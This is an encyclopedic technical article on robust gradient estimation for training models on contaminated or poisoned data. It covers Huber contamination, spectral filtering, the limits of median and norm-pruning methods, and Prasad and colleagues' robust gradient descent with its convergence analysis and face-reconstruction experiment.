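# Robust gradient estimation as a defense for stochastic optimization

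## Training on contaminated data as the estimation of a mean

Robust gradient estimation is a family of methods for fitting statistical and machine-learning models when some of the training data are wrong. The errors may be accidental, such as mislabeled tissue samples in a gene-expression study, or planted by an attacker, which security researchers call data poisoning. Ordinary training is vulnerable to both because each step averages the gradients from many examples, and one extreme gradient can move the average arbitrarily far. These methods keep the model and the loss function but replace the average with an estimate that is less sensitive to extreme values.

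### Risk and gradient descent

A model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector w. A loss function ℓ(w; z) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on one example z. In linear regression, where z consists of inputs x and a response y, the usual loss is half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)². Whoever trains the model wants a low loss on data yet to come, so the real target is the population risk, the expected loss over the distribution P of clean examples:

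R(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)], with z from P.

We cannot compute R because we do not know P. The standard substitute is the empirical risk, the average of ℓ(w; zᵢ) over the n training examples z₁, …, zₙ. The gradient of a function is the vector of its d partial derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent moves in the opposite direction. It starts from some w and repeats the update w ← w − η·g, where g is the gradient of the empirical risk at the current w and η is a small step size.

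Stochastic gradient descent saves computation by averaging gradients over a small random sample of examples, a minibatch, at each step. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg, 2026) reviews how such inexact gradients affect optimization algorithms. On clean data, the minibatch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size.

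### The gradient as a mean

Under mild conditions one can differentiate inside the expectation, which gives the identity that the whole subject rests on:

∇R(w) = E[∇ℓ(w; z)].

The per-example gradient ∇ℓ(w; z) is the gradient of the loss on one training example at the current parameters. In linear regression it is (w·x − y)x. The population gradient is the mean of these vectors over clean data, and ordinary training estimates it with the sample average. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, concluded that any robust mean estimator can replace this average. Such an estimator approximates the clean mean of a set of vectors even when some of them are corrupt. Each training step computes the n per-example gradients at the current w, applies the estimator to them, and uses the result to update w. Older methods in robust statistics mostly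 changed the loss function instead, and the versions with the strongest guarantees often required too much computation to be practical.

Each per-example gradient depends on a single example, so an attacker who controls a share ε of the examples controls at most a share ε of the gradients, whatever w is.

A mean estimator's guarantee normally assumes a fixed distribution, but after the first step w depends on the same examples that the estimator is about to use, which complicates the reduction. Prasad and colleagues get around this by splitting the data and using a fresh portion for each step, which they regard as a convenience for the proof. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), whose algorithm *Sever* filters per-example gradients, instead require the clean gradients to behave well at every permitted w simultaneously.

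A one-parameter example shows how a single bad response can distort the plain average. Suppose 100 examples all have x = 1 and y = 2, and the model is y = wx, so the right slope is 2. At w = 1 every per-example gradient is (1 − 2)·1 = −1, so the average is −1 and descent raises w. If one response is changed from 2 to −98, its gradient becomes 99, the hundred gradients sum to zero, and descent stops at w = 1, half the right value. If that response is −998 instead, the average is +9, and w moves away from 2 and settles at −8. More extreme responses would lower w without limit. The median of the gradients at w = 1 remains −1 in all these cases.

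The corrupt example need not look absurd, either. With x = 10 and y = 0, its gradient at w = 1 is (10 − 0)·10 = 100, which is large because the input enters the gradient twice. This is enough to cancel the gradients of the other 99 examples, so the fitted slope ends just below 1.

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) makes the general point about the mean and gives the corresponding guarantee for the median. If a share ε of n draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 is corrupt, the median still lies within about 1/√n + ε of the true mean. This solves the problem in one dimension, but gradients have d coordinates, where d is often in the thousands or far more, and finding an estimator that is both accurate and computable in that setting took decades.

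### How large the error must be

A robust estimate is still an estimate, and its error depends on how widely the clean gradients scatter. The gradient covariance bound σ² is an upper limit on their variance in every direction: for every vector v of length 1,

E[(v·(∇ℓ(w; z) − ∇R(w)))²] ≤ σ².

Let δ be the probability that the procedure fails. For the mean of any random vector with such a bound, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, prove that fairly simple reweighting algorithms reach, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of order

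σ√(d/n) + σ√(log(1/δ)/n) + σ√ε,

provided that the share of the data they trim stays below one third. (Their own first term is somewhat sharper, since it uses the total variance over all coordinates in place of σ²d.) More data shrink the terms that contain n. The last term stays where it is however large n becomes, and at ε = 0.01 it amounts to a tenth of σ, up to a constant.

No estimator can remove that term if σ is all we know about the clean data. Suppose that the clean values are all 0 except for a share just under ε, which equal σ/√ε. The variance is about σ² and the mean about σ√ε. An adversary who replaces the rare values with zeros leaves the same sample as clean data that really are all 0. Any estimator gives the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it must be wrong by at least about half of σ√ε. This error is worse for descent than ordinary sampling noise. Noise with mean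 zero largely cancels over many steps or in larger batches, but Berahas and colleagues show that a persistent error of fixed size generally limits the accuracy that any number of steps can guarantee.

### What the adversary may see and change

Theorems in this field hold against an adversary with stated powers, and two definitions cover most of the literature. In Huber contamination, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, every example comes independently from the mixture

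(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the clean distribution and Q is whatever distribution the adversary likes. The adversary may choose Q with full knowledge of P but commits to it before any data exist. As Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, put it, this adversary is oblivious to the clean points and can only add to them. Prasad and colleagues work in this model.

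Strong contamination gives the adversary more power. The adversary inspects all n clean examples, then replaces any εn of them with arbitrary ones. Because replacing an example also removes it, the adversary can delete the clean examples that carry rare information, as in the argument about zeros above. The theorems about Sever and the error rate of Oliveira and colleagues both hold in this model.

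Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, place a third adversary between these. This adversary must choose the corruptions before seeing the sample, but the corrupt points need not be independent of one another. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare adversaries who can make the same kinds of change and differ only in whether they see the sample first. Any algorithm that withstands the adversary who doesn't see the sample can be made to withstand the one who does by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it, which the adversary cannot predict.

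Their theorem requires a sample that grows with the fourth power of the original, so 1,000 examples become a trillion before any constants. Some polynomial increase is unavoidable. Estimating how many of m possible values a uniform distribution uses takes about √m samples if the adversary commits to deletions before seeing the sample, and about m if the adversary sees it first. The equivalence shows what is possible in principle, but the choice of adversary model still matters for a training set of fixed size.

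In either model ε must stay below one half, because a corrupt majority could be mistaken for the clean data. Most algorithms also take ε as an input, though Kamath notes that knowing it usually matters little. Neither adversary changes the loss function, the training code or the data on which the finished model will run. ε describes the whole data set, and a minibatch can contain a larger fraction of corrupt examples. If 1 percent of the examples are corrupt, a random batch of 100 contains at least one of them about 63 percent of the time, and three or more about 8 percent of the time.

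### Curvature, and what a good gradient buys

The benefit of a robust gradient depends on the shape of the risk. The definitions compare a function f with its tangent plane at w.

| Kind of function | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | f never dips below any of its tangent planes | f(v) ≥ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) for all v, w |
| Strongly convex | f rises above every tangent plane at least as fast as a fixed parabola | f(v) ≥ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (m/2)‖v − w‖² for all v, w, with m > 0 |
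| Nonconvex | f dips below a tangent plane somewhere | f(v) < f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) for some v, w |

The numbers m and L are the smallest and largest curvatures of the risk f, and L gives the upper bound f(v) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (L/2)‖v − w‖². The condition number is κ = L/m. For linear regression with inputs centered at zero, m and L are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, so two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 100 give κ = 100. The risk then forms a long, narrow valley in which gradient descent is slow. Strong convexity is easily lost in logistic regression, for example, because the curvature approaches zero as w grows, and Prasad and colleagues have to restrict w to a bounded set to keep m positive.

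Suppose now that descent has reached a point where the true gradient ∇R(w) is small, and let w* be the minimizer of R. If R is strongly convex, adding the inequality in the table for the pair (w, w*) to the one for (w*, w) gives

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇R(w)‖/m.

A gradient of length 0.1 means that w is within 0.1 of the optimum when m = 1, but only within 10 when m = 0.01. If R is merely convex, the excess risk R(w) − R(w*) is at most ‖∇R(w)‖·‖w − w*‖, which is useful as long as w cannot be far from w*. If R is nonconvex, a small gradient shows only that w is an approximate critical point. No small change to w reduces the risk much, but the risk may still be high.

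Some nonconvex problems are convex near the true parameters. Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, study models in which the response is a known curve applied to w·x, plus noise. The squared loss is convex everywhere only when the curve is a straight line. For a broad class of other curves, with Gaussian inputs, they prove that the risk is convex within a ball around the true parameters whose radius does not depend on d. The convex theory therefore applies to a robust method that starts inside the ball.

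### What poisoners want, and what the theorems bound

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies poisoning by aim in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An availability attack ruins the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs in general; an early one made a spam filter reject so much legitimate mail that it was of little use. Targeted poisoning changes the output only on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

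The theorems on robust gradient estimation bound the clean population risk R, or the size of its gradient, or the distance to its minimizer. That matches the aim of an availability attack exactly. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) the availability attacker's goal is a high value of E[ℓ(w; (x, y))] over clean pairs, which is R(w) itself. The backdoor attacker's goal in the same notation is a low value of

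E[ℓ(w; (x ⊕ T, y′))],

where x ⊕ T is a clean input with the trigger T added and y′ is the output the attacker wants. This quantity does not occur in R. Clean inputs practically never carry the trigger, so a model can have the lowest possible population risk and a working backdoor together. Targeted poisoning slips through for a similar reason. If the chosen inputs make up one in 100,000 of the clean distribution, getting every one of them wrong raises the error rate by 0.001 percentage points, far less than the slack that a term like σ√ε leaves. There is some irony here, since availability attacks are also the ones that NIST describes as usually visible in ordinary accuracy metrics, although by then the training run is over and paid for.

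A bound on the parameters themselves can give more protection. In a linear model, if ‖w − w*‖ is small, the output on any input x, with or without a trigger, differs from that of the optimal model by at most ‖w − w*‖·‖x‖. A backdoor can therefore have little effect unless the trigger is very large. This protection comes from strong convexity, and a theorem that guarantees only an approximate critical point of a nonconvex risk provides no equivalent.

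## From robust losses to spectral filters, 1964 to 2017

Huber's 1964 paper, which introduced the contamination mixture, also proposed a remedy. Under the squared loss, an observation's influence grows in proportion to its residual r, the gap between prediction and response. Huber's loss is quadratic up to a threshold c and linear beyond it:

½r² if |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − ½c² otherwise.

The derivative of the Huber loss is the residual clipped to the interval from −c to c. The loss works well for estimating the center of a set of numbers because no single number can contribute more than c to the equation that determines the estimate.

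In regression, each example's gradient is the clipped residual times x, and clipping does not limit x. Suppose 99 examples have x = 1 and y = 2, as in the earlier one-parameter model, and one corrupt example has x = 1000 and y = 0. With c = 1, each clean example contributes at most 1 to the total gradient, while the corrupt one contributes up to 1000. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the corrupt point, with a slope of about 0.0001 instead of 2.

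At that slope the loss is about 0.005 on the corrupt example and 1.5 on each clean one, so a rule that deletes the examples with the largest loss would delete the clean ones first. In their experiments with Sever, Diakonikolas and colleagues also found that coordinated outliers often had a lower loss under the fitted model than the real data did. Attacks on data sanitization rely on this too. Dropping large residuals is safer when only the responses can be corrupt, which is the setting of most hard-thresholding methods for regression.

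### Medians and random subsets

If the inputs can be corrupt as well, the natural place to intervene is the mean of the gradients. Statisticians had several ways to extend the median to vectors. The simplest takes the median of each coordinate separately. If the clean points come from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, each coordinate is off by about ε, and the d errors combine into a vector of length about ε√d.

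The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Every data point contributes a vector of length 1 to the gradient of that total, however far away it is. This limits each outlier's influence, as Huber's loss does, but the error can still grow with the dimension d. The clean points lie about √d from their mean, in nearly perpendicular directions. If the estimate moves a distance s from the mean, the clean points oppose the move by only about s/√d on average, while an ε share of outliers in a single direction contributes ε. The two balance at s = ε√d. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) proved in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* that an adversary can force an error of this order.

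John Tukey's median from the 1970s avoids the factor √d because it is chosen to be central along every direction at once. Computing it is NP-hard in general, and the usual approximations get worse as d grows. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that recent methods with strong guarantees seemed unusable even on a regression "with a 2000 by 50 matrix or so".

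RANSAC (random sample consensus, 1981) fits the model to a small random subset, counts how many other points lie close to the fit, and keeps the best of many tries. A model with d parameters needs at least d points, and if a share ε of the data are outliers, the chance that d random points are all clean is about (1 − ε)^d. For ε = 0.01, that is 37 percent when d = 100 but one in 23,000 when d = 1000. The method therefore tolerates only a share of outliers of order 1/d, as Diakonikolas and colleagues point out in the Sever paper.

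### Why pruning by norm stops at 1/√d

One could also delete points that lie unusually far from the rest. With d = 1000 and variance 1 in every direction, a Gaussian point lies about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the mean, and nearly all points fall between 29 and 34. A distance-based rule must therefore keep every point in that range to avoid deleting clean data.

An attacker can therefore place 1 percent of the points at distance 31.6, all in the same direction. Each point has an ordinary norm, but together they shift the mean by 0.01 × 31.6 ≈ 0.32. The clean points don't shift the mean this much because their deviations point in different directions and largely cancel.

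For general ε and d, the shift is ε√d. Keeping it below one standard deviation requires ε to be at most about 1/√d, which is 3 percent for a thousand parameters and 0.1 percent for a million. Earlier polynomial-time methods all had limits of this kind, and could tolerate only a share of errors that shrinks polynomially with d (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*).

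### A shifted mean leaves a trace in the variance

That paper and the one by Lai and colleagues appeared independently in 2016. Both overcame the barrier by observing that outliers must lie in a common direction to move the mean, and that this raises the variance along that direction.

In the example, the variance along the attacker's direction is 1 without outliers. With 1 percent of the points at distance 31.6 it becomes

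0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 31.6² ≈ 10.9.

The top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix points along this direction, so nobody needs to know it in advance. If the attacker places the outliers at distance 10, they shift the mean by 0.1 and only about double the variance, to 1.98. Someone who knows only that the clean variance is bounded by some constant cannot treat that increase as suspicious, so the outliers stay in the data.

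In general, an ε share of outliers must lie at an average distance of s/ε to shift the mean by s, which adds about ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. The added variance is comparable to the natural variance σ² when s = σ√ε. Checking the variance therefore detects larger shifts but can miss smaller ones. In the example, √ε is 0.1, which equals the shift caused by the outliers at distance 10.

This reasoning also runs in reverse. A small top variance certifies that the mean is accurate, whatever the corrupt points are. Write μ_g for the mean of the clean points in the set and μ_b for the mean of the corrupt ones, which make up a share ε. The mean of the whole set lies at distance s = ε‖μ_b − μ_g‖ from μ_g. Along the line through μ_g and μ_b, the variance of the whole set is at least the variance between the two groups,

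ε(1 − ε)‖μ_b − μ_g‖² = (1 − ε)s²/ε.

If no direction has variance above λ, then s ≤ √(ελ/(1 − ε)). When λ is a constant multiple of σ², this bound is of order σ√ε.

The remaining clean points may have a biased mean, because the adversary can delete an ε share of the clean points. Along any direction, the deleted points have a mean squared deviation of at most about σ²/ε, because otherwise they alone would push the variance of the original clean sample above σ². Their average deviation is therefore at most about σ/√ε, and deleting them moves the mean by at most about σ√ε. Apart from sampling error, the total error is of order σ√ε and does not depend on d. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, every known robust mean estimator of this kind relies on some version of this certificate.

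### The spectral filter

The certificate says when to stop. If the top variance is too large, some points have to go, and the spectral filter chooses them by how far out they lie along the top direction. The 2017 version by Diakonikolas and colleagues assumes only a bound on the covariance. With the data scaled so that σ = 1, it works as follows:

1. Compute the mean μ̂ and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
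2. Find the direction v with the largest variance, and call that variance λ.
3. If λ ≤ 9, stop and return μ̂.
4. Otherwise let a be the largest deviation |v·(x − μ̂)| among the points. Draw a random number Z between 0 and 1 with density 2z, delete every point whose deviation is at least Za, and go back to step 1.

The density in step 4 is chosen so that the probability of deleting a point is proportional to its squared deviation. A point with deviation t is deleted if Z ≤ t/a, which happens with probability (t/a)². The expected number of deletions from any group of points is therefore the group's sum of squared deviations divided by a². When λ exceeds 9 and ε is small enough, the clean points contribute at most a third of the total sum, so a pass deletes on average at least two corrupt points for every clean one.

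The filter can delete some clean points and leave some corrupt ones. Corrupt points scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean ones, but their effects on the mean mostly cancel. An unlucky draw can delete many clean points in one pass, but the proof limits clean losses over the whole run to a share of 9ε with probability at least 5/6. About (d/ε) log d examples suffice for an error of order σ√ε.

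The filter's advantage over norm pruning depends on the constants and grows with dimension. At d = 1000 and ε = 0.01, the outliers at distance 31.6 produce a variance of 10.9, only narrowly above the threshold of 9. Outliers at distance 28 would pass the filter and cause a shift of 0.28, barely less than norm pruning allows. At d = 100,000, norm pruning allows a shift of 3.2, while the filter's limit is still about 0.28. The authors also found that a naive implementation of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic settings. For their experiments, they tuned the cutoff until the filter deleted 0.5 to 1.5 times the expected share of outliers.

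The filter performed well with that tuning. In one set of experiments, 10 percent of the points were corrupt, d ran from 100 to 400, and the sample had 1000 points per dimension. The excess error of the plain mean, norm pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC grew with d, while the filter's error was close to that of the mean of the clean points. The authors chose the noise to evade obvious pointwise rules, but they did not optimize an attack against the filter.

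A second experiment used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. The two main directions of variation in the data roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Added noise destroyed the map, and a filter for covariance estimation restored most of it. The filter also removed real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four data points. A small group that differs consistently from the majority looks much like a coordinated attack, and no variance test can distinguish the two.

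### Two other algorithms from 2016

Lai and colleagues instead first discard points outside a ball of radius proportional to √d. This limits the total variance that the remaining outliers can add, so they cannot greatly inflate the variance in half of all directions. The algorithm then uses the covariance to split the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. It accepts the sample mean in the low-variance half and repeats the process in the other until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. The errors from different rounds are perpendicular, so their squares add, and about log₂ d rounds contribute a factor of √(log d) to the total error. Prasad and colleagues later applied this recursion to gradients.

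The 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues had no such factor for Gaussian data. It contained a filter and a convex programming method, which gives every point a weight and searches for weights that make the covariance look like that of uncorrupted data. Under the original analysis, the convex programming method needed fewer samples than the filter, but it relied on the ellipsoid method, a general optimization algorithm too slow for large problems. The 2017 paper removed most of the difference in sample requirements with a better analysis of the filter, which needs only repeated eigenvector computations.

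### The best possible error

The unavoidable error depends on the assumptions made about the clean data. The survey gives the following rates, up to constants, for unlimited examples and data with variance at most 1 in every direction.

| Assumption on the clean data | Order of the error | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance bounded, otherwise unknown | √ε | 0.10 |
| Covariance equal to the identity, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
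| Covariance equal to the identity, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.021 |
| Gaussian with identity covariance | ε | 0.010 |

Polynomial-time algorithms reach all of these rates except the Gaussian one, for which the survey describes an algorithm that takes time exponential in d. Knowing the covariance helps because even a modest excess of variance then reveals outliers, including those at distance 10 in the example. The covariance of per-example gradients is unknown and changes with the parameters w, so one can usually assume only an upper bound on it, and √ε is the relevant rate.

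For a finite sample, the error bound of Oliveira and colleagues is already optimal up to constants. With a fixed probability of failure and clean covariance matrix Σ, it simplifies to

√(Tr Σ/n) + √(‖Σ‖ε).

Here Tr Σ is the total variance over all coordinates and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. In *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024) define an optimal robust mean estimator as one that achieves this bound with probability at least 9/10. With identity covariance, d = 1000 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at n = 100,000, and more data can at best halve their sum. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, Tr Σ is much smaller than d‖Σ‖ and far fewer examples are enough.

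*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) proves that iterative filtering, unchanged, nearly achieves the best possible rate even when the permitted probability of failure is very small. This is a stronger guarantee than the first analysis of the filter gave.

### From means to models

All of this work concerned the mean of a fixed set of points. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced the first general method for fitting models. The method applies to any convex loss, even when clean examples are a minority of the data.

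The method gives each example i its own parameter vector wᵢ, so that a corrupt example cannot directly alter the parameters of a clean one. It then minimizes

Σ cᵢ ℓ(wᵢ; zᵢ) + λ Tr Y,

where all the wᵢ must lie inside an ellipsoid described by the matrix Y. The penalty λ Tr Y keeps the ellipsoid small and draws the vectors together. The weights cᵢ start at 1. A corrupt example can still stretch the ellipsoid, so the algorithm checks whether an average of many other examples' parameters would fit example i nearly as well as wᵢ does. If not, it lowers cᵢ and solves the problem again.

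Let α be the fraction of the data that is clean, r the radius of the permitted parameter set, and S the largest standard deviation of the clean gradients over all directions and all permitted w. The final ellipsoid contains parameters whose excess risk is of order Sr/√α. S is the sample counterpart of the σ in the gradient covariance bound, so robustness here already depends on the spread of per-example gradients, although the algorithm never filters them.

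No method can identify a single right answer when α is below one half. For strongly convex losses, this method instead returns a list of about 1/α candidates, at least one of which is close to the optimum. A user can then pick out that candidate with a few verified examples. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, and learners that combined them with trusted data inherited the error.

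This generality required a lot of computation. With 10,000 examples and 1000 parameters, the optimization has ten million unknowns in the vectors wᵢ and another half million in Y. It is a semidefinite program, which means its constraints require matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. There are 10,000 such constraints, each on a matrix with 1001 rows, and the program must be solved again after every change of weights.

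The bound is also loose when most of the data are clean. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that it approaches Sr rather than zero as α approaches 1, whereas the errors of the 2016 mean estimators vanish with ε. They call their bound for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs essentially vacuous. It is of order 1/√α, which is at least 1, while the model with w = 0, which ignores its input, has an excess risk of at most log 2 ≈ 0.69. A loose upper bound need not mean poor results, but in the Sever paper Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a significant loss of performance relative to ordinary training even when the data contain no outliers.

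## Robust gradient descent for convex losses, from 2018

In February 2018, Prasad and colleagues released a paper, published in a journal in 2020, that used a single parameter vector, unlike Charikar and colleagues, who had given every example its own parameters. Their method kept the ordinary training loop and the same loss, but made each step of the minimization robust. The resulting estimate is the point where the loop ends, which need not minimize any particular function of the data.

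### An estimator with two kinds of error

Their analysis asks little of the gradient estimate g(w). At any fixed w, with probability at least 1 − δ, it must satisfy

‖g(w) − ∇R(w)‖ ≤ α‖w − w*‖ + β,

where w* again minimizes the population risk R. The first part of the error fades as descent approaches w*, while the second part stays. Both α and β depend on the number of examples, on δ and, for contaminated data, on ε.

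The loop splits the n examples into T equal portions and computes g from a fresh portion at each step. If the updated point w − ηg lies outside the permitted set of parameters, the loop replaces it with the nearest point in the set.

Suppose that the curvature of R lies between m and L, that α is smaller than m, and that the step size is η = 2/(m + L). Define the contraction factor

ρ = √(1 − 2ηmL/(m + L)) + ηα,

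which is then below 1. (Prasad and colleagues write κ for it.) With probability at least 1 − δ, every step t up to T satisfies

‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ ρ^t ‖w_0 − w*‖ + β/(1 − ρ).

The proof separates what an exact gradient would do from what the error adds. On a one-dimensional parabola with curvature h, an exact step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. The chosen η balances the two extreme cases: 1 − ηm equals (L − m)/(L + m), and 1 − ηL is the same number with a minus sign. A standard inequality for strongly convex functions extends this to many dimensions and to risks that are not quadratic, so an exact step shrinks the distance at least by the factor (L − m)/(L + m). The square root in ρ equals this fraction. The error in g displaces the new point by at most η(α‖w_t − w*‖ + β), and moving to the nearest permitted point never increases the distance to w*. Altogether,

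‖w_{t+1} − w*‖ ≤ ρ‖w_t − w*‖ + ηβ.

Applying this inequality repeatedly gives the series 1 + ρ + ρ² + …, which never exceeds 1/(1 − ρ). Each of the T estimates fails with probability at most δ/T, so all of them succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof ends with ηβ/(1 − ρ), but the printed theorem omits the factor η. The printed bound is therefore looser when η is below 1, and the proof does not support it when η is above 1. The bound in the proof simplifies to β/(m − α), which can also be derived directly. At distance s from w*, the true gradient has length at least ms, and the estimate's error is at most αs + β. The estimate can be zero only if the error is as large as the true gradient, so descent can get stuck only where s ≤ β/(m − α).

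### A worked case

With m = 1, L = 3, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and an initial distance of 10, the step size is 0.5, the square root is 0.5, and ρ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The printed theorem gives a floor of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The term that depends on the starting point falls below this floor at the eighth step, when it is 10 × 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.17. Prasad and colleagues recommend stopping at about that point, because each additional step leaves fewer examples for the others, which raises β.

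With the version in the proof, the floor is 0.125, and the distance is at most 6.05 after one step, 3.68 after two and 0.29 after eight.

Changing α has a different effect from changing β, as the same case shows:

| α | β | ρ | Floor, β/(m − α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | no guarantee |

Doubling β doubles the floor without changing the speed of descent. Raising α slows the descent and raises the floor. At α = m the guarantee disappears, because the error can then be as long as the gradient and cancel it. Berahas and colleagues make the same distinction for inexact gradients in general, but they measure the α part of the error relative to the length of the true gradient instead of the distance to w*. When this relative error is below 1, −g points downhill, and for a strongly convex risk, α < m guarantees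 that.

### Estimating the gradient under Huber contamination

The theorem holds for any estimator that meets the definition. For Huber contamination, Prasad and colleagues adapted the recursion of Lai and colleagues, which takes the plain average in the low-variance half of the space and repeats the process in the other half. To find a rough center in each round, they take the shortest interval in each coordinate that contains slightly less than a share (1 − ε)² of the values, and average the values inside it. They then discard the gradients outside the smallest ball around this center that contains slightly less than the same share of the gradients, and split the space by the principal components of those that remain. When one dimension is left, they average over the shortest interval again, whereas Lai and colleagues take the median.

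The analysis assumes bounded fourth moments, which means that the fourth moment of the clean gradients in any direction is at most a constant times the square of their variance. If σ² is the gradient covariance bound, the error for unlimited data is then of order

σ√(ε log d).

At ε = 0.01 and d = 1000 this is 0.26σ, compared with 0.1σ for the spectral filter, constants aside in both cases.

The bound is much weaker for finite samples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its sampling error contains the term (εd²/n)^(1/4), which falls to √ε only when n reaches about d²/ε. In the same case, a single step would need 100 million examples, whereas the optimal mean estimators described earlier need about 100,000. The estimator may perform better than its analysis shows, but a user who wants the guarantee needs either that many examples or a different estimator. Prasad and colleagues say that any better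 mean estimator would immediately improve their results.

### Why α limits the contamination and β the accuracy

Linear regression shows where the two constants come from. Let Δ = w − w*, and let the response be w*·x plus independent noise u with variance s². The per-example gradient is then

(x·Δ)x − ux.

The first term grows with the distance from w*, because a bad fit has large residuals, and these scatter the gradients. The second term remains even at w*. If the inputs have bounded fourth moments, the variance of the gradient in any direction is at most of order L²‖Δ‖² + s²L. The error of the Huber estimator is proportional to the square root of this variance, so up to constants

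α = L√(ε log d) and β = s√(Lε log d).

The requirement α < m means that the contamination ε must be below a constant times 1/(κ² log d), where κ = L/m is the condition number. Raising κ from 1 to 100 lowers the tolerable contamination by a factor of 10,000. The noise in the responses doesn't affect this limit, but it determines the error floor. With noiseless responses, β is zero, and descent converges to exactly w* despite the corrupt data, as long as ε is below the limit.

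For some models, ε need only be below some constant that does not depend on κ. In an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood is a fixed function of w minus a statistic of the example. Only the statistic is random, so the scatter is the same at every w and α is zero. In logistic regression, the residual always lies between −1 and 1, so α is again zero.

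Every gradient estimator can tolerate only a limited ε. Prasad and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs with identity covariance and noise of variance 1. At distance s from w*, the true gradient has length s, and contamination makes an error of about ε√(1 + 2s²) unavoidable. If this error exceeds s, the data are compatible with a gradient of zero, and an adversary can hold descent at its starting point however many examples there are. Far from w*, the error and the gradient both grow in proportion to s, so a large enough constant ε can block progress from any distant start. Close to w*, the error exceeds the gradient only when s is smaller than about ε. The guarantee for their algorithm is weaker, at √(ε log d), which they acknowledge is not optimal.

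### Reconstructing covered faces

In their test on real data, Prasad and colleagues restored photographs of partly covered faces. They used the Cropped Yale collection, which has 38 subjects and images of 192 by 168 pixels. They computed 20 eigenfaces, the principal components of a set of face images, from eight mildly lit images per subject. They then placed ten blocks of 30 by 30 pixels at random on one test image per subject, and repeated this ten times.

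Restoring an image is a linear regression in which every pixel is an example. The inputs are the values of the 20 eigenfaces at that pixel, the response is its brightness, and the fitted coefficients describe the whole face. The blocks corrupt 28 percent of the 32,256 pixels, or less if they overlap. The error is the root mean square difference from the original image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

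| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Eigenfaces fitted to the uncovered image (best possible) | 0.05 |
| Robust gradient descent | 0.09 |
| SCRRR, a robust regression method designed for this task | 0.13 |
| TORRENT, which refits repeatedly to the examples with the smallest residuals | 0.175 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.21 |

The error of robust gradient descent was 0.04 above the best possible, half the gap of its closest rival. The linear model only approximates faces, so the method also worked under some misspecification. On some images, every method failed.

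The test is still easier in two respects than the threat the theory addresses. The blocks corrupt only the responses, because the eigenfaces come from clean images, and the blocks are placed at random rather than chosen to defeat the estimator. TORRENT has strong guarantees when only the responses are corrupted, which makes its poor result here more surprising.

### Fresh data, an unknown ε and repeated estimates

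Using new examples at every step can waste a lot of data. If α is zero, shrinking the initial distance a thousandfold takes 10 steps at κ = 3 and 346 at κ = 100. In the second case, each gradient estimate would use less than 0.3 percent of the examples. Prasad and colleagues say that a more complex argument, covering all w at once, could probably remove the need to split the data. Their experiments also suggest that the split is unnecessary.

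The effect of splitting also depends on the adversary model. Under Huber contamination, every portion comes from the same mixture. An adversary who edits the finished sample can do more damage if the split is predictable, because they can put all the corrupt examples in one portion. With ten portions and ε = 0.01, that portion would be 10 percent corrupt. Splitting at random after the corruption prevents this.

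A second difficulty is that the estimator needs ε as an input. The usual way to choose an unknown setting is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest average loss on held-out data, but the held-out data also contain outliers. A robust average would be better, but computing it also requires ε.

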